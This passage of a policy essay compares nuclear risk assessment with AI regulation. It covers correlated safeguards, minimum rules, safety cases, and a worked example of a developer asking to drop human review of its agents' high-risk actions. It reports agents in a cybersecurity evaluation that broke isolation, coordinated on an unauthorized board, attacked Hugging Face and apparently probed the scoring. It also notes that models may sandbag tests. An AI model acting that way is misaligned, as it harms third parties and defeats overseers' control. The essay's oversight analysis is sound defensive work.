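| A plant design that changes slowly | Models that developers frequently retrain or replace |
| Components whose failure rates analysts can combine | A trained network that engineers cannot divide into parts with known failure rates |
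| Physical laws that limit what the plant can do | Behavior that nobody can predict from first principles |
| A defined end point, such as core damage | Many kinds of harm, often caused by what other people do with the system |

Nuclear data also have gaps, especially on large pipe breaks and operator errors, but most of a nuclear PRA concerns ordinary equipment that engineers have tested many times. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing modern AI to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

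Tests can show that an AI model is able to do something dangerous, but a failed attempt does not show that it is unable, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring the ability out. Test results therefore set only a lower limit on what the model can do, and a safety argument usually requires an upper limit.

Capability measurements can be least reliable for the most capable models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A safety argument that depends on a model staying below a 30-hour horizon would therefore lack a reliable measurement to support it.

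Controlled trials can supply better evidence for a single step in a risk model, but their results quickly become outdated. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial of whether mid-2025 AI models help novices with laboratory biology. Their result cannot show how much a 2026 model would help.

Trials also need many participants when success is rare. Suppose 5 percent of novices can complete a difficult procedure without AI and 10 percent can with it. With 75 people in each group, researchers would expect about four successes without AI and seven or eight with it, a difference that could easily arise by chance. They would need more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that doubling. Even a trial that large would measure only one of the steps needed for an attack.

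### Safeguards that fail together

In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. Ee and colleagues recount that one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's breakup disabled two more, so a single switch prevented the detonation. An analyst who had multiplied the four failure probabilities as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the danger.

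AI developers face the same problem when they rely on several copies of a model, or on keeping those copies isolated from each other. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

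Although one incident during a test cannot show how often isolation fails, it is enough to show that assessors should not treat agents as independent just because the designers meant to keep them apart. Even without contact, copies of one model are likely to make some of the same mistakes because they have the same training.

Suppose a developer has three copies of a model check every risky action, and each copy misses one harmful action in ten. If the copies fail independently, all three will miss a harmful action one time in 1,000. If half of each copy's misses have a cause common to all three, this happens about one time in 20, or 50 times as often. A fourth copy would hardly help. A person, or a simple program that blocks certain actions outright, would help more because they are less likely to fail from the same cause, which is why the NRC required backup shutdown equipment of a different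 design.

### What a fixed rule for AI can require

Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that regulators should demand deterministic proof of safety against them. They concede that nobody can supply this proof today. A nuclear designer can work from a short list of design-basis accidents, but a general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for such a list. A model may also circumvent a rule, and nobody can safely test a real loss of control. They therefore call for urgent research into AI systems that engineers can prove safe.

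Such research would be valuable, but nuclear regulators never required so much. Their fixed rules, such as the one on backup shutdown equipment, reduce risk but don't bring it to zero, and even the French standard of practical elimination does not require certainty.

A regulator can therefore write minimum rules for AI without waiting for provable safety, as long as an inspector can check compliance. For example, a rule could require that staff be able to cut off an agent's network access within a minute, which they can demonstrate in a drill. This is a much better rule than "the model must never help an attacker", which no test can confirm. Other rules could require protection of the model's files against theft, a monitor of a different design from the agent it watches, and prompt reporting of serious incidents.

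The regulator can also prescribe an assumption in place of a list of accidents. For example, it might adapt the single-failure criterion to AI by requiring a developer to show that it could still prevent serious harm if any one safeguard failed completely, whatever the cause. Because one cause can defeat several safeguards, the rule should count safeguards as one if they use the same model or depend on the same network barrier.

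### Four ways to combine rules and estimates

| Arrangement | What a low risk estimate can do | Closest nuclear example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum rules that no estimate can waive | Nothing | The 30-day limit on repairs, which applies however long the PRA would allow | A useless rule may survive for years |
| Estimates used to add rules | Nothing, though a high estimate can justify a new rule | The rules on failed shutdowns and station blackout | A danger that nobody has estimated may lead to no rule |
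| Estimates used to justify departures | Support a request to drop a safeguard | Regulatory Guide 1.174 | An error in the estimate may remove the protection against that error |
| A safety case that must satisfy both | Support part of the argument | British safety cases | The developer writes the case to persuade, and may leave out what does not fit |

These arrangements can operate side by side, and the NRC uses the first three for different requirements. For AI, the case for using risk estimates to add rules is much stronger than the case for using them to justify departures from rules. A developer that overestimates a risk may pay for an unnecessary safeguard, but one that underestimates it and drops a safeguard may discover the mistake only through an accident. Nuclear operators have also used PRA more readily to relax requirements than to add them, so an AI regulator should make developers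 report findings that support adding safeguards as well as findings that support removing them.

A safety case can bring rules and estimates together, but it does not replace a risk model. Touzet and colleagues see risk models as one source of evidence for a safety case. They explain that someone writing a safety case looks for enough evidence to support a claim that the system is safe, while a risk modeler looks for ways it could cause harm. A well-argued case can therefore leave plausible accidents unexamined. Wisakanto and colleagues add that one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. Requiring developers to meet minimum rules as well would leave some protection if that happened.

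European law already combines fixed duties with risk analysis. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU AI Act uses a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI adds detail, and Touzet and colleagues note that it calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Its third draft also covered how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, according to Wisakanto and colleagues.

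The European approach thus resembles Part 53, under which the NRC requires a risk analysis but lets the reactor developer propose much of its content. An AI developer with a low risk estimate must still evaluate its model and report incidents, but the estimate may affect which safeguards the developer considers necessary.

OpenAI's safety-case proposal of September 2026 fits the last row of the table only if the case must also meet minimum rules that apply however strong the developer's argument is. If a persuasive enough case could replace every safeguard, the arrangement would be closer to using estimates to justify departures from the rules.

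### A request to drop human review

This invented example uses the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174 to judge a request from an AI developer whose agents operate its own computer systems. A minimum rule requires two checks on any high-risk action, such as changing security settings or sending data outside the company. An automated monitor examines the action first, and then a person must approve it. The developer says human approval slows its work and wants to rely on the monitor alone.

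The developer expects its agents to attempt ten seriously harmful actions a year. It estimates that the monitor misses one in 1,000 of them, that the human reviewer misses one in five of those that get past the monitor, and that staff fail to reverse one in ten of the remaining actions before they do serious harm.

With human review: 10 × 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 in 10,000 per year

Without human review: 10 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000 per year

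The increase is 8 in 10,000 per year. Suppose the regulator normally accepts increases of up to 10 in 10,000 per year. The request falls within that limit, and the regulator then considers the five principles.

The developer has complied with this principle by openly asking for an exemption. It would not have complied if it had kept a reviewer who approved hundreds of actions at a time without reading them.

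**Defense in depth.** The NRC's preference for equipment over human action makes sense because engineers know how reliable a valve or an automatic control is. Nobody knows this about the monitor to the same degree, so the same reasoning doesn't support replacing a person with it. The human reviewer is also the only check of a different kind. If the developer built the monitor from the same model as the agents, it may share their blind spots.

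The monitor's **safety margin** is the difference in capability between the most capable agent it has reliably caught in tests and the agents it will have to watch. If the developer tested it only on last year's agents, the margin may be zero or negative. If nobody can reliably measure the new agents' capabilities, the developer cannot show that there is any margin.

**Small increase in risk.** The monitor caught all 3,000 harmful actions that testers tried. This supports a miss rate of at most about 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence, but only if real attempts resemble the tests. If agents behave differently in real work and the monitor misses 1 attempt in 50, the increase in risk is 1.6 in 100 per year, which is 16 times the limit.

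The developer promises to restore human review if the monitor starts to miss harmful actions. But the monitor would miss only one harmful action every 100 years at the claimed rate, or one every five years at the worse rate. Without the reviewer, the company might not notice a miss when it happened. Testers could instead plant 1,000 realistic harmful attempts a year in the agents' ordinary work. At the worse rate, the monitor would miss about 20 of these in the first year.

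The regulator should refuse the request as written, because the evidence on defense in depth, margin and monitoring is inadequate. It could let the developer drop human review first for actions that staff can easily reverse, if the developer plants test attempts and uses a monitor based on a different model. The permission should end when the developer introduces a new agent, because that agent may differ substantially from the one tested, whereas a reactor pump changes little in the year after its test.

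### Rules that go out of date

Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds avoid locking in safety measures too early. The regulator sets the acceptable risk, and companies can look for better or cheaper ways to achieve it. A rule that names a particular technique can soon lose its value. For instance, if a rule required a filter that examines each message to a model separately, attackers could spread a dangerous request over several messages while the developer still complied with the rule. The NRC's rule on failed shutdowns had a similar problem when utilities adopted new fuel that made the required equipment less effective.

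A regulator can reduce this problem by specifying the function and the test and letting the developer choose the technique. It might require a safeguard that stops a stated share of attacks by independent testers, who update their methods every few months. It can also give each rule an expiry date, so that somebody has to justify keeping it. These changes make rules harder to enforce, but a risk threshold is no easier to enforce. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would need a great deal of expertise to check companies' risk estimates and might have to make their own.

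Critics can also object that nobody has proved that the available AI safeguards work. That is a good reason not to make the whole safety argument depend on one of them, but a weaker reason to require none, because the same lack of evidence makes it hard for a developer to show that its model is safe without them. The regulator does have to prevent developers from citing a safeguard as a reason to weaken other protection before they have shown how well it performs.

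### Estimates that developers can shape

A developer that may release its model only if the risk is below a limit has a strong reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues say that subjective estimates let companies reach the result they want and make it seem more plausible. They suggest that regulators check the estimates and that companies bring in more varied and external assessors. Companies could also split a scenario into steps and ask separate assessors about each one, so that no single assessor decides the final result.

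Splitting the work has limits. Errors that look small individually can multiply, so if a biological attack has five steps and each assessor's probability is half what it should be, the final estimate is too low by a factor of 32. The developer also still chooses the scenarios and provides much of the evidence. As another safeguard, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate that remains after the assessors discuss their differences. This protects against a group becoming too optimistic through discussion, but not against bias among assessors who all depend on the same company for their income. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that poor incentives could seriously degrade the results.

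The better protection is to apply the minimum rules however low a developer's risk estimate is, so that the developer gains less by manipulating the estimate. The developer could still use a low estimate to argue against a new rule, so the regulator needs its own access to test results and incident reports.

### Whether nuclear power is the right comparison

Critics can reasonably doubt that methods developed for nuclear reactors will work for frontier AI. Unlike a reactor, a frontier AI system can search for weaknesses in its own containment, and thousands of strangers try to turn it to new uses. Its worst accidents also wouldn't develop through physical processes that engineers can study, as a reactor's do.

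The survey by Touzet and colleagues partly answers this objection. Cybersecurity specialists also face adaptive attackers and have poor data on rare disasters, yet they combine fixed and probabilistic methods. But a survey of five industries cannot show that the combination made any of them safer, and most of them had much better engineering evidence than AI developers. Touzet and colleagues also expect risk modeling to become harder as models improve, because tests may stop distinguishing between models and some models may deliberately perform badly on them.

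These differences affect some parts of the nuclear system more than others. A rule that a developer must not rely on one safeguard needs no failure data, and it becomes more useful when the AI system may be searching for gaps. The numerical guidelines for relaxing requirements need a lot of data. The Atomic Energy Commission published the basic design criteria in 1971, but its successor, the NRC, issued the general guide for risk-informed relaxations only in 1998. In the 27 years between, operators recorded equipment failures and most built a PRA. An AI regulator that began by granting waivers based on risk estimates would lack a comparable record.
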